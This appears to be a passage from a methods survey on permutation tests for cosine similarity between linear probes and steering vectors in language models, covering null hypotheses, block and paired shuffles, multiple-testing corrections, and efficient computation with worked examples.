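Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, measured a similar error for probe accuracy in simulations with no real effect. Resampling the items while keeping the fitted probe gave false positives in 3.0% to 8.7% of runs, at a nominal rate of 5%. A permutation test that refitted the probe gave 2.0% to 2.5%. Braun also subtracted an estimated baseline from the accuracies and at first treated it as known. On real models, the baseline varied more than the null distribution, and accounting for this raised the one significant p-value from 0.0075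 to 0.0745. Subtracting a reference cosine before testing, such as the cosine with a control concept, raises the same problem.

*A multiple hold-out framework for Sparse Partial Least Squares* notes that a permutation test with nested cross-validation has to repeat the hyperparameter search in every permutation. This can change the null for cosines a lot, because shuffled labels offer nothing to predict and cross-validation will tend to choose a strong penalty for them. In the worked spectrum, the null standard deviation against a real probe along the strongest component is 0.039 for a ridge penalty of 40 and 0.363 for a very large one. If the penalty of 40 was tuned on the real labels, reusing it for the shuffles could make the null nine times too narrow. The 0.039 is correct if the researcher fixed the penalty at 40 before seeing the labels. The best solution is therefore to fix the penalty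 in advance or choose it on statements that the test doesn't use.

The same applies to choosing a layer. If someone computes the cosine at 32 independent layers and reports the largest, at least one layer would pass a 5% test by chance 81% of the time. Layers are correlated in practice, so the true figure is lower, but it is hard to guess. *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad, 2026) avoids guessing by choosing the best layer again for every permutation, so the null distribution includes the advantage of picking the best of many layers.

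### Three null hypotheses

"The cosine is no higher than chance" can mean several things, and each needs its own shuffle.

| Null hypothesis | What to shuffle | What to refit | Where the shuffled cosines lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither set of labels is related to its activations | both sets of labels, independently | both probes | around 0 |
| The city labels are unrelated to the city activations, with the translation probe taken as given | the city labels | the city probe | around 0 |
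| The two datasets have the same distribution, and so the same truth direction | which dataset each statement belongs to | both probes | a little below 1 |

Shuffling only one dataset's labels gives a null distribution that depends on the fixed probe, so the result can differ sharply from shuffling both. If both datasets have the spectrum from the worked example and we shuffle both sets of labels, our observed cosine of 0.20 has a two-sided p-value of about 0.10. If the translation probe lies along the strongest component and we shuffle only the city labels, about 60% of the shuffled cosines are that large (this calculation and the next are our own).

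Shuffling both sets of labels can also give false positives when only one set is meaningless. With the same spectrum, the one-sided 5% threshold for this test is about 0.20. If the translation probe is real and lies along the strongest component, but the city labels are nonsense, the cosine between the two probes exceeds 0.20 about 30% of the time. This isn't an error in the test, because its null hypothesis is that both sets are meaningless, but a reader would conclude that cities and translations share something.

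Shuffling one set of labels at a time is safer. We can fix the translation probe and shuffle the city labels, then fix the city probe and shuffle the translation labels, and report the larger p-value. A claim about overlap requires both sets of labels to matter, so both tests must reject the null hypothesis, and no further correction for multiple testing is needed.

The test also works when one of the directions isn't a probe. Qin and colleagues compared their axis with the first principal component of the 75 role vectors, which doesn't depend on the labels, so they rebuilt only the axis for each shuffle. The cosine was 0.972 in Qwen3-8B, or 62 standard deviations from zero by the random-direction null. About 21 of the 20,000 shuffles gave a cosine at least that large in absolute value (p = 0.0011), so the result is still significant, but far less overwhelming than the cosine suggests. The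 first component held 52.6% of the variance, so the earlier formula gives the shuffled cosines a standard deviation of √0.526, or 0.73.

### Testing whether two directions are the same

We use the third null hypothesis to test whether the directions differ, rather than whether they are similar. We pool the statements, repeatedly split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, fit a probe on each group, and compute the cosine between the two probes. An observed cosine below nearly all of these shuffled cosines is evidence that the directions differ. This is much better than comparing the observed cosine with 1, because noise also pushes the shuffled cosines below 1.

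However, the shuffle assumes that the two samples come from the same distribution, not just that their directions are equal. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (Chung and Romano, 2013) shows that a permutation test is exact under this assumption but can fail when only a parameter, such as the mean, is equal. For a difference in means, the test remains approximately valid in large samples if the samples have equal sizes or equal variances. Otherwise, the permutation distribution has roughly the variance you would get by dividing each sample's variance by the other sample's size and adding the results. For example, if one sample has 993 members and twice the variance of another with 13,541, a nominal 5% test rejects about 14.5% of the time even though the means are equal (our calculation from the paper's formulas).

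Statements about cities and statements about Spanish words differ in topic, so their activations will differ in distribution regardless of how the model represents truth. Rejecting this null hypothesis would tell us little about the truth directions.

Chung and Romano correct the test by dividing the statistic by an estimate of its standard error before permuting. *Prepivoted permutation tests* (2021) instead uses one minus a large-sample p-value as the test statistic. Neither method applies directly to a cosine near 1, because both rely on estimates with approximately normal errors, and an estimate of a cosine whose true value is 1 can only be too low. A statistic based on the difference between the two weight vectors would probably be easier to correct.

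### A worked case with emotion words in three languages

Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) ran both kinds of test on cosines in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*. They used word embeddings rather than activations from a language model, but the method is the same. They asked whether emotional meaning is organised along the same directions in English, Polish and French, using published lexicons of human ratings of words for valence (how pleasant they are), arousal and dominance (how much control they suggest).

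| Language | Words in the lexicon | Words used in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| English | 13,915 | 13,541 |
| Polish | 4,905 | 3,584 |
| French | 1,031 | 993 |

The embeddings for the three languages had been rotated into a shared space, so that translations lie close together. In each language, Sikora and colleagues fitted a direction that predicts the ratings, which they call a gradient. They used partial least squares, a regression method that builds its prediction from a few combined components. With a single component it has a closed form:

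βⱼ = (1/sⱼ)(Zᵀỹ)ⱼ, g = β/‖β‖

Z holds the embeddings with every coordinate scaled to unit variance, ỹ holds the standardised ratings, and sⱼ is the standard deviation of coordinate j. Dividing by sⱼ converts the weights back to the original coordinates. If the ratings took only two values, β would point along the difference in means with each coordinate divided by its variance. Shuffled gradients should therefore follow the covariance of the embeddings much as shuffled differences in means do.

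The test statistic is the cosine between two gradients, ρ = g_A·g_B. The full models used two to four components, but the permutations used only one, because this fixes the gradient's orientation and makes ρ reproducible. For the comparison to be valid, the observed ρ must come from the same one-component fit.

**The alignment test** shuffles the ratings among the words within each language, refits both gradients, and recomputes ρ. This is the first null hypothesis in the table. After n shuffles, the p-value is

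p_align = (1 + number of shuffles with ρ⁽ᵗ⁾ ≥ ρ) / (n + 1)

**The difference test** is for the third null hypothesis. It pools the words of two languages, shuffles the language labels while keeping the group sizes, and fits one gradient per group. The formula is the same, except that it counts shuffles with ρ⁽ᵗ⁾ ≤ ρ.

With 1,000 shuffles, the alignment test gave p < 0.001 for all seven comparisons. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, so no shuffled cosine reached the observed one in any comparison. Sikora and colleagues also resampled the words within each lexicon to compute a 95% interval for each cosine ρ, given by tanh(arctanh ρ ± 1.96σ), where σ is the standard deviation of arctanh ρ over the resamples.

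| Pair | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Polish | 0.87 to 0.89 | 0.79 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| English and French | 0.69 to 0.80 | 0.64 to 0.73 | no French ratings |
| Polish and French | 0.64 to 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.74 | no French ratings |

They centre the interval on the observed cosine because resampling noise lowers the average resampled cosine. But sampling noise has also lowered the observed cosine, and the interval doesn't correct for that. The French lexicon is by far the smallest, so noise may account for part of the gap between the French pairs and the English–Polish pair.

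The alignment result is convincing despite the weakness of shuffling both sets. The cosines are large, and the researchers had removed the first principal component of the embeddings, which should narrow the null. In the worked spectrum, this removal would cut the standard deviation of the cosine between two shuffled probes from 0.141 to 0.060. The researchers also interpret a small p_align as showing that two languages recover the same emotional dimension, but the test only rules out meaningless ratings. Ratings of two different emotional dimensions could also produce a small p_align. Comparing English valence with Polish dominance would have shown how specific the alignment is.

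The difference test is less well justified. Sikora and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability is only approximate, because they use each full lexicon and the lexicons contain different words. A low p-value may therefore reflect which words the lexicons contain. They then looked for words along the difference between the gradients, a step their procedure reserves for significant differences. Some of the word clusters they found were plausible, such as violence and illness on the Polish side of arousal. Others consisted of Polish towns, Québécois surnames and American counties, which they attribute to the texts used to train the embeddings.

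### Two directions fitted on the same words

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, used permuted labels for a different comparison. Their theory predicts that the direction between two values of a concept aligns with the weights of a probe for that concept, but not with those of probes for other concepts. They tested 27 concepts, each defined by 4 to 228 word pairs such as "accept" and "accepts" or "actor" and "actress". For each concept, they computed the mean difference between the two sides of the pairs and trained a logistic probe to distinguish them. They then computed the cosine between each mean difference and each probe's weights. In the LLaMA-2 and Pythia models, the resulting 27 × 27 table was close to the identity matrix, as predicted.

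However, Liu and colleagues had computed the concept directions and the probe weights from the same word pairs, which could inflate the values on the diagonal. They therefore added two checks. In one, they computed the concept direction from half of the pairs and trained the probe on the other half. In the other, they trained the probe on permuted labels to see how much alignment to expect by chance. They present the results as heat maps rather than p-values and conclude that the alignment on the diagonal is real. The alignment also persisted across different random splits.

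The permuted baseline would not have been enough without the split. If a concept is meaningless and its labels are random, a difference in means and a probe fitted to the same words and labels will still agree, because both reflect the same chance differences in the activations. If activations varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions, an unpenalised ridge probe and a difference in means fitted to the same 100 random labels would have a cosine of about 0.99 (our own calculation). Permuting only the probe's labels breaks this agreement, so the shuffled cosines would have a standard deviation of only about 0.10, and the meaningless concept would easily pass the test.

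Splitting the pairs solves the problem, at the cost of noisier estimates. A concept with four word pairs has only two left for each half. The alternative is to keep all the pairs, shuffle the labels once per round, and refit both directions on the same shuffled labels. The null cosines would then be about 0.99 as well, and the test would correctly find nothing. (Word pairs also restrict which shuffles are legitimate, which is a separate matter.)

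### From a count to a p-value

If b of the B shuffled cosines are at least as extreme as the observed one, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

If b of the B shuffles match or exceed the observed cosine, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1), not b/B. If the null hypothesis is true, the observed cosine is one more draw from the same distribution as the shuffled ones, so it is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that b or fewer shuffles match or exceed it is therefore (b + 1)/(B + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) describes the same correction as adding the original labelling to the set of random ones.

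Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, calculate how often the wrong formula, b/B, gives false positives. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 5%, the rate is 9.5%. With 1,000 shuffles it is 5.1%, which is harmless for a single test but not for many. If someone tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, and none of them has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero. No correction for multiple testing can remove these false positives, because multiplying zero by any number still gives zero.

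The p-value can never fall below 1/(B + 1), however strong the alignment is. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, so two results at that value can't be ranked by strength. The p-value also varies from run to run because the shuffles are random. Near 0.05, its standard deviation is about 0.007 with 1,000 shuffles and 0.002 with 10,000, so it's worth running more shuffles when a result is borderline.

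With few units to shuffle, the number of distinct labellings limits how small the p-value can be. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad permuted labels across 16 whole benchmark subjects, eight in each class, which allows 12,870 labellings. Swapping the two classes leaves their statistic unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/12,870, or 0.00016. With five subjects in each class, it is 1/126, or 0.008. The minimum doubles in the same way for the absolute cosine between a fixed direction and a probe trained on balanced classes, because swapping all the labels only reverses the probe.

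A one-sided test counts shuffled cosines at or above the observed one. It suits a prediction about the cosine's sign, such as that the city and translation probes both point from false to true. A two-sided test compares absolute values. It is the right choice if a negative cosine would also have been reported as a finding, and it is necessary when the sign is arbitrary, as for a principal component. The null is roughly symmetric around zero, so a two-sided p-value is about twice the one-sided value. Switching from a two-sided to a one-sided test after seeing the result therefore doubles the false positive rate.

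### Correcting for many pairs

Azizian and colleagues used seven datasets, which give 21 pairs of probes. The simplest correction for multiple tests is Bonferroni's, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, m. For any corrected result to reach 0.05, the smallest p-value that B permutations can give, 1/(B + 1), has to be at most 0.05/m.

| Comparisons | Example | Minimum number of shuffles |
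|---|---|---|
| 1 | one pair of probes | 19 |
| 7 | the emotion gradients | 139 |
| 21 | all pairs among seven datasets | 419 |
| 729 | every entry of a 27 × 27 table | 14,579 |

These are minimums, and with so few, a single shuffled cosine above the observed one makes the result non-significant. Ten times as many would be sensible.

The maximum-statistic correction, which Westfall and Young introduced, avoids this growth. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes it for brain images, where each point in the image is a test. For probes, it works like this:

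1. In each round, shuffle the labels of every dataset once and refit every probe once.
2. Compute the cosines for all pairs and record only the largest absolute value.
3. For each pair, compute the corrected p-value as (1 + the number of rounds whose maximum is at least the pair's observed absolute cosine)/(B + 1).

A pair is then significant only if its cosine exceeds the maximum that chance produces across all the pairs. Every pair has to use the same shuffles within a round, because this preserves the correlations between cosines that share a probe. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise uses a single permutation for all layers in each round when it compares the layers of two models and takes the maximum. According to *PERMUTOOLS*, a software package for such tests, the maximum correction misses fewer real effects than the Bonferroni correction. *Fast and Memory-Efficient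 Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015) found that reliable results require 1,000 to 10,000 permutations.

The null distributions of probe cosines can differ greatly in width between pairs. In the worked spectrum, with one probe fixed, the standard deviation ranged from 0.013 to 0.363 depending on that probe's direction. Nearly every maximum across pairs would come from the widest distributions, so a cosine of 0.20 in a narrow pair would not be significant despite being 15 standard deviations from zero. Dividing each cosine by its own null standard deviation before taking the maximum makes the pairs more comparable.

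The correction also requires subset pivotality, which means that the cosines of the unrelated pairs have the same joint distribution whether or not other pairs are related. Shuffling every dataset at once violates this condition because, as noted earlier, a meaningless probe has larger cosines with a real probe that lies along a strong component than with another meaningless probe. We therefore suggest shuffling one dataset at a time, keeping the other six probes fixed, taking the maximum of their cosines with the shuffled probe, and applying Bonferroni's correction across the seven datasets. This requires at least 139 shuffles per dataset.

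### Making the test cheap

This pseudocode shuffles one set of labels and runs a two-sided test. The function `fit` stands for the whole procedure, including any tuning.

```
u   = unit(fit(X_translations, y_translations))    # stays fixed
obs = dot(u, unit(fit(X_cities, y_cities)))

count = 0
repeat B times:
    z = random_permutation(y_cities)
    v = unit(fit(X_cities, z))
    if abs(dot(u, v)) >= abs(obs):
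        count = count + 1

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)
```

To shuffle both sets, permute the translation labels inside the loop as well and refit `u` each time.

For the difference in means, all the shuffles can be computed at once, without a loop. Let X be the matrix of activations, with one row per statement. Let L have one column per shuffle, with 1/n₁ for each statement labelled "true" in that shuffle and −1/n₀ for each labelled "false". The columns of XᵀL are then the shuffled differences in means. With 100 statements, 4,096 dimensions and 10,000 shuffles, this takes about 4 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds.

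We can also do almost all of the computation without handling 4,096-dimensional vectors. To compute each cosine, we need only the shuffled direction's inner product with u and its length. The inner products are (Xu)ᵀL, and the squared lengths come from the 100 × 100 matrix XXᵀ, which we compute once. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* uses the same method for other similarity measures. For one of them, 200 permutations took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an older consumer graphics card.

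Ridge regression is almost as cheap. With centred activations and λ defined as before, the weights for a labelling y are proportional to

Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y

The matrix in brackets doesn't involve the labels, so a single factorisation serves every shuffle:

```
K = X * transpose(X)                       # n by n, computed once
F = factorise(K + n * lambda * I)          # once
V = transpose(X) * solve(F, Z)             # Z holds one shuffled labelling per column
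cosines = (transpose(u) * V) / column_lengths(V)
```

If the penalty λ must be retuned for each shuffle, one eigendecomposition of K can be reused for every value of λ. Braun chose ridge over logistic regression for this reason. Braun estimates that the permutation stage takes seconds on a laptop for 1,000 items per class, 24 layers and 1,000 permutations.

Logistic regression has no such formula, so we have to refit it for every shuffle. With fewer statements than dimensions, we can still make each fit much smaller, because the penalty doesn't change when we rotate the space and the weights lie in the span of the activations. We can rotate the centred activations of 100 statements into the 99 dimensions they span, fit there, and rotate the weights back. This gives exactly the same solution but fits only 99 weights instead of 4,096.

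*Faster permutation inference in brain imaging* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2016) compares ways to use fewer permutations. One is to stop once a set number of shuffles have exceeded the observed value, which saves the most time on clearly insignificant results. Another is to fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the tail of the null distribution, which gives p-value estimates below the floor of 1/(B + 1). For cosines, the fitted tail needs checking against a longer run, because a few strong components can give the null an unusual shape. Replacing logistic regression with ridge regression is also legitimate, as long as the observed cosine comes from ridge probes too.

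## Which structure in the data must survive the shuffle?

A permutation test compares the real labelling with others that would have been equally likely if the null hypothesis were true. If someone decided separately for each of 100 city statements whether to make it true or false, any arrangement of 50 "true" and 50 "false" labels qualifies. In many datasets most arrangements don't qualify, because whole documents share a label or because each positive example is paired with a negative one. A shuffle that breaks this structure produces labellings the dataset could never have had, and their cosines form the wrong null distribution.

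### Exchangeability

*Permutation inference for the general linear model* requires the observations to be exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under every permutation. Exchangeable observations need not be independent, but every pair must be equally correlated. Tokens usually aren't exchangeable, because two tokens from the same document resemble each other more than two tokens from different documents.

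A free shuffle can fail when the labels and the activations follow the same grouping, but correlated activations alone do not invalidate it. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, simulated measurements on small families of twins and siblings. Free shuffling kept false positives at the nominal 5% when only the measurements or only the explanatory variable was similar within families. When both were, free shuffling gave too many false positives, and shuffles that respected the families brought the rate back to 5%, with a slight loss of power. The same should hold for probes. If a researcher tosses a coin for every token's label, a free shuffle is valid however similar the tokens are.

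Winkler and colleagues also analyzed data from about 500 people in a brain-imaging project that recruited many twins and siblings. When they shuffled the data freely, they found significant associations between height, weight or body mass index and four small regions of the cortex. None of the four stayed significant when they used only shuffles that preserved the family structure.

The table lists common designs, with the number of labellings each allows in a small example.

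| Design | What could have been different under the null | Shuffle | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels set one statement at a time | any statement's label | freely, keeping the class sizes | 100 statements: 10²⁹ |
| Contrastive pairs | which member is the positive one | swap within pairs | 50 pairs: 10¹⁵ |
| Templates or topics that contain both labels | the labels inside each group | within groups | 10 groups of 10: 10²⁴ |
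| Labels set per document, task or person | the label of the whole unit | permute whole units | 10 documents: 252 |

Designs can be nested. If each document has one label and topic is a nuisance variable, the shuffle swaps labels between whole documents, but only within the same topic.

### Twenty documents are not 10,000 tokens

Suppose we have 20 documents of 500 tokens each, ten honest and ten deceptive, and every token inherits its document's label. Let B be the covariance between documents and W the covariance within them. By the earlier derivation, shuffling labels across tokens gives a difference in means with covariance (1/5,000 + 1/5,000)(B + W). Shuffling labels across whole documents gives a covariance of (1/10 + 1/10)(B + W/500).

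Suppose the total variance is 100, of which 10 lies between documents, and the variance along a fixed real probe is 4, of which 3 lies between documents. These numbers are invented, and the calculation is our own.

| | Token shuffle | Document shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the component along the real probe | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| Typical length of the shuffled direction | 0.20 | 1.43 |
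| Standard deviation of the cosine | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The token shuffle makes the null distribution for the component 19 times too narrow. Most of this error cancels in the cosine, which divides by the length of the shuffled direction, because that length is also too small. The null distribution for the cosine is still 2.7 times too narrow, so meaningless document labels would appear significant at the 5% level about half of the time.

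The token null would instead be too wide if nearly all of the variance along the real probe lay within documents. But a difference-in-means probe for document-level labels is a difference between document averages, so it tends to lie along directions in which documents differ.

The earlier minimum for small samples applies here too, but it depends on the number of documents, not statements. If two document-level labels are shuffled independently across the same 20 documents, the cosine between their differences in means has a standard deviation of at least 1/√19, or about 0.23, however long the documents are.

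*Permutation inference for the general linear model* requires blocks to be the same size when whole blocks are swapped, but documents rarely are. A simple solution is to average each document's activations into one vector before fitting the probe.

### Whole tasks and whole people

Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad demonstrated the failure with a meaningless label. They split 16 benchmark subjects alphabetically into two groups of eight and trained a probe on OLMo 3 7B to distinguish them. When examples from every subject appeared in both training and test data, the probe had an F1 score of 0.802, where chance is about 0.5. None of 9,999 shuffles of individual examples matched that score (p = 0.0001). When they instead tested on subjects absent from training and permuted the labels of whole subjects, the F1 score was 0.574 and p was 0.228. The first probe had presumably learned to recognise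 subjects, much as a probe on a control task learns to recognise words. The two tests differed in both the test data and the shuffle, so they don't show how much each contributed to the difference.

Shuffling whole units allows few distinct labellings when there are few units. In their main study, the label was whether a subject mostly tests knowledge or reasoning, and one statistic was the largest standardised gap between the class means at any layer. Five subjects in each class allow only 252 relabellings, or 126 distinct splits. To meet the preset threshold of p < 0.01, the real split had to give a larger gap than all 125 others. In each of the five models, between one and three other splits gave a gap at least as large, so p ranged from 0.016 to 0.032 and no model met the threshold. With eight subjects in each class, from a different benchmark, three of the five models met it.

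A test with few units also has little power. On the panel of 16 subjects, an artificial shift was added between two arbitrary groups, along each of ten random directions in turn, and the part of the activations predictable from prompt wording was then removed. The test detected none of the shifts of up to two standard deviations and only half of the shifts of four standard deviations. A non-significant result from 16 units is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect.

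Permuting the right units doesn't remove confounding. On the larger panel, probes on the activations beat the task-level null in all five models, but a probe given only the prompt text did nearly as well. The activation probes scored 0.017 to 0.070 higher in F1, and the difference was not significant in any model.

Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, used both kinds of shuffle on recordings of brain activity cut into four-second segments. In the seizure data, every patient contributed segments with and without a seizure, so Zare shuffled labels within each patient. In the dementia data, all of a person's segments share one diagnosis, so Zare shuffled diagnoses across participants and gave each person's new diagnosis to all of their segments. Each score is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive segment above a random negative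 one.

| Task | Segments | People | Shuffle | Real score | Null mean and standard deviation | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or not | 9,712 | 23 | within each patient | 0.793 | 0.502 ± 0.010 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | 13,170 | 65 | whole participants | 0.836 | 0.503 ± 0.073 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | 11,267 | 59 | whole participants | 0.687 | 0.498 ± 0.090 | 0.0198 |

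The tasks and models differ, so the table alone can't show that the choice of shuffle caused the difference in width, but a textbook formula for the spread of this score suggests it did. For 65 independent people, 36 of them with Alzheimer's, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.073, the same as that of the measured null. For 13,170 independent segments, it gives 0.005 (our calculation). In the last row, shuffling segments would have put the real score more than 30 standard deviations above chance. When whole participants were shuffled, the real score was about two standard deviations above chance, and one of the 100 shuffles matched it.

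### Swapping within pairs

In contrastive pairs, such as "accept" and "accepts", the null hypothesis is that either member could equally well have been the positive one. The right shuffle therefore swaps the members of randomly chosen pairs, which flips the sign of the difference dᵢ for each swapped pair. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* requires the errors to be independent and symmetric around zero for sign flipping, but allows their variances to differ. For pairs, symmetry follows from the null hypothesis, which makes dᵢ and −dᵢ equally likely. Because the variances can differ, the same test can include pairs with large differences and pairs with small ones.

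A free shuffle gives some pairs two positives and others two negatives, so the shuffled directions pick up differences in topic between pairs. Real labels can't produce these differences, because each topic appears once on each side. Suppose a fixed real direction carries 37% of the squared length of the pair differences, like the vector that Luo and colleagues studied. Suppose also that topic accounts for 90% of the total variance and that the direction carries only 1% of the topic variance. Swapping labels within pairs then gives null cosines with a standard deviation of √0.37, or 0.61. A free shuffle gives √(0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.37), or 0.21, which is about three times too narrow (our own derivation).

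With few pairs, the test may be unable to reach significance. The smallest concepts that Liu and colleagues tested had four word pairs. Four pairs allow only 16 sign patterns, so even a one-sided p-value can't fall below 1/16, or 0.0625.

Swaps also fail to isolate the concept if the positive member of each pair always differs in some other way. If the positive answer is always option A, for example, the test can reject the null hypothesis because of the letter alone. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check for this because answer order never varied in the data behind their sycophancy vector. They also tested whether their three successful vectors would still pass if swaps were slightly unequal in probability. None passed this conservative check at a sensitivity parameter of Γ = 1.10, which in the usual definition lets one orientation of a pair be 1.1 times as likely as the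 other, or 52% against 48%.

When several differences share a source, their signs should flip together. *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state* describes such a test for brain recordings. The test inverts a participant's entire curve over time, which keeps the curve's shape and treats the participant as the unit. Similarly, if 128 contrastive pairs come from eight templates and the template determines which answer comes first, we should flip all pairs from a template at once. That leaves 2⁸ = 256 sign patterns instead of 2¹²⁸.

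### Unbalanced groups and correlated labels

Shuffling within groups keeps the number of positives in each group fixed. If that number differs between groups, the shuffled directions have a non-zero mean. Suppose 40 of the 50 true city statements are about Europe, but only 10 of the 50 false ones. If we shuffle within continents, the "true" group still contains 80% European statements and the "false" group 20%. The average shuffled direction is therefore

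0.6 × (mean of the European statements − mean of the others)

If the gap between these means has a length of 10, and the variance within continents totals 3,040 as in the worked spectrum, we calculate that shuffled directions have an average cosine of about 0.56 with the Europe direction. If a translation probe has a cosine of 0.3 with the Europe direction, the null mean for its cosine with the city probe is about 0.17. The actual cosine between the two probes has to exceed that value, because geography alone would produce it.

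The more closely the labels follow the groups, the fewer distinct labelings a within-group shuffle can produce. If every European statement were true and every other statement false, the shuffle would change nothing, and no permutation test could separate the effect of truth from that of geography.

Suppose each statement has a truth label and a sentiment label, each balanced, and the two labels agree on 75% of statements. Their correlation φ is then 0.5. Even if neither label is related to the activations, the two difference-in-means directions share most of their noise, and their expected cosine is about φ. To include this overlap in the null, we apply the same permutation to both columns of labels, so that they still agree on 75% of statements. Permuting the columns separately would centre the null on zero and make a cosine of 0.5 look significant.

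### Two vectors that share a negative set

Researchers often build several steering vectors by subtracting the same neutral examples from different positive sets, which makes the vectors point in similar directions even if no concept is present. Suppose sets A, B and N each contain n examples from the same distribution, with covariance Σ (the derivation is our own).

1. The mean of each set equals the population mean plus an independent error: e_A, e_B or e_N. Each error has an average squared length of tr Σ/n.
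2. The population mean cancels in both vectors, leaving v_A = e_A − e_N and v_B = e_B − e_N.
3. In the inner product v_A·v_B, products of different errors average zero. Only ‖e_N‖² remains, with an average of tr Σ/n.
4. Each vector contains two errors, so its average squared length is 2 tr Σ/n.
5. The expected cosine is therefore about ½.

With p examples in each positive set and q in the shared negative set, the expected cosine is p/(p + q). A negative set ten times as large as each positive set lowers it to 0.09. As with the earlier nulls, enlarging all the sets by the same factor doesn't help.

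The matching shuffle pools the three sets, reassigns examples to the roles A, B and N, and subtracts the same shuffled N from both A and B. For an effective dimension of 50, as in the worked spectrum, the null cosines have a mean near 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.11, so an observed cosine of 0.6 is about one standard deviation above chance. Shuffling the two contrasts independently would make it appear more than four standard deviations above chance. Another remedy is to give each vector its own half of the negative set, which returns the null mean to zero but makes both vectors noisier.

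In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) built directions for anger, happiness, sadness and surprise in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Kuli computed each direction from 800 clips from ten speakers, subtracting the same neutral average for all four. At one layer, the directions for anger and happiness had a cosine of 0.69. When Kuli built the two directions in each comparison from different speakers, cosines between emotions fell by roughly a third. Kuli attributes the fall to speaker identity that the original directions had shared.

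That comparison also separated the neutral clips and halved the number of speakers behind each direction. Between the two halves, the anger directions had a cosine of only 0.65 and the happiness directions 0.60, so differences between speakers made up over a third of their squared length. If emotional and neutral speech vary equally between speakers, we estimate that no longer sharing a neutral average and using fewer speakers would together lower the cosine from 0.69 to about 0.47, a fall of 32%. The speakers' neutral voices could therefore explain the whole fall, even if the emotional clips contained no speaker identity.

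A shared negative set doesn't force a high cosine when the concepts are strong. The sadness direction was built with the same neutral clips as the others, but the cosine between sadness directions from different speakers exceeded sadness's cosine with any other emotion by 0.58. For the other three emotions, that margin was 0.01 to 0.05. Separating the speakers can't remove a systematic difference between neutral and emotional recordings, such as loudness, which would contribute to every direction built this way.

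### The same prompts at two layers

A researcher might try to show that a model represents truth stably by fitting probes at layers 15 and 16 on the same statements and computing the cosine between their directions. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, so most of an activation at layer 15 is still present at layer 16. Probes fit to the same meaningless labels at both layers will therefore also have similar directions.

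Let xᵢ and zᵢ be the activations for statement i at the two layers, with their means subtracted. Let S₁ and S₂ be their covariances and C their cross-covariance. If one permutation assigns the labels at both layers, the differences in means are δ̃₁ = Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ and δ̃₂ = Σᵢ aᵢzᵢ. The weights aᵢ are the same in both sums: 1/n₁ for a shuffled "true" label and −1/n₀ for a shuffled "false" one. The average inner product is then (1/n₁ + 1/n₀) tr C, and the average squared lengths are the same factor times tr S₁ and tr S₂. The factor cancels, so

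mean of the null cosine ≈ tr(C) / √(tr S₁ · tr S₂)

We derived this ourselves. The trace of C takes little compute because it is the sum of the inner products xᵢ·zᵢ divided by n − 1. For ridge probes with M = (S + λI)⁻¹ at each layer, the mean becomes tr(M₁CM₂) / √(tr(M₁S₁M₁) · tr(M₂S₂M₂)).

If the layers in between add something uncorrelated with what was already there, C equals S₁ and the null mean is √(tr S₁/tr S₂). Adding 10% to the variance gives a mean of 0.95, doubling the variance gives 0.71, and quadrupling it gives 0.50. If later layers partly cancel earlier ones, the mean is lower.

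If the labels are shuffled independently at the two layers, the null mean is zero, because each direction is fitted to a different random split of the statements. In the worked spectrum the standard deviation would be about 0.14, so a cosine of 0.95 would be almost seven standard deviations above zero. Probes trained on random labels would pass this test just as easily, as long as both layers used the same random labels. Independent shuffles therefore detect that the two probes share statements and labels, which is true by design. The joint shuffle, which uses the same shuffled labels at both layers, tests whether the truth direction is more stable across layers than a direction fitted to an arbitrary split of the same statements.

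A concept can also be less stable than an arbitrary split if the model rotates it between layers. Comparing absolute values would miss this because the null is no longer symmetric around zero, so a two-sided test should compute a p-value for each tail and double the smaller one.

Nguyen and colleagues compared steering vectors from different layers, each for a different hint on the same benchmark. Three of the vectors, from layers between 12 and 41, had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other. The paper justifies comparing them directly because the residual stream is additive. Additivity does make the comparison meaningful, but it can also raise the null mean. If the vectors shared questions, the matching null would shuffle by question and use the same shuffle for every hint and layer. The study's random-direction baseline can't show how much of the similarity any shared questions would explain.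 A fourth vector didn't align with the other three, so shared questions alone would not have aligned every pair.

### Token positions and labels that change along a text

The same formula applies to probes at two token positions in the same prompts, with C as the cross-covariance between positions. Each position has its own residual stream, which starts from its own token, and only attention carries information between them. The null mean may therefore be much lower than between adjacent layers, but it can still be high if both positions reflect the same topic. It's safest to compute tr C and use the same label permutation for both positions.

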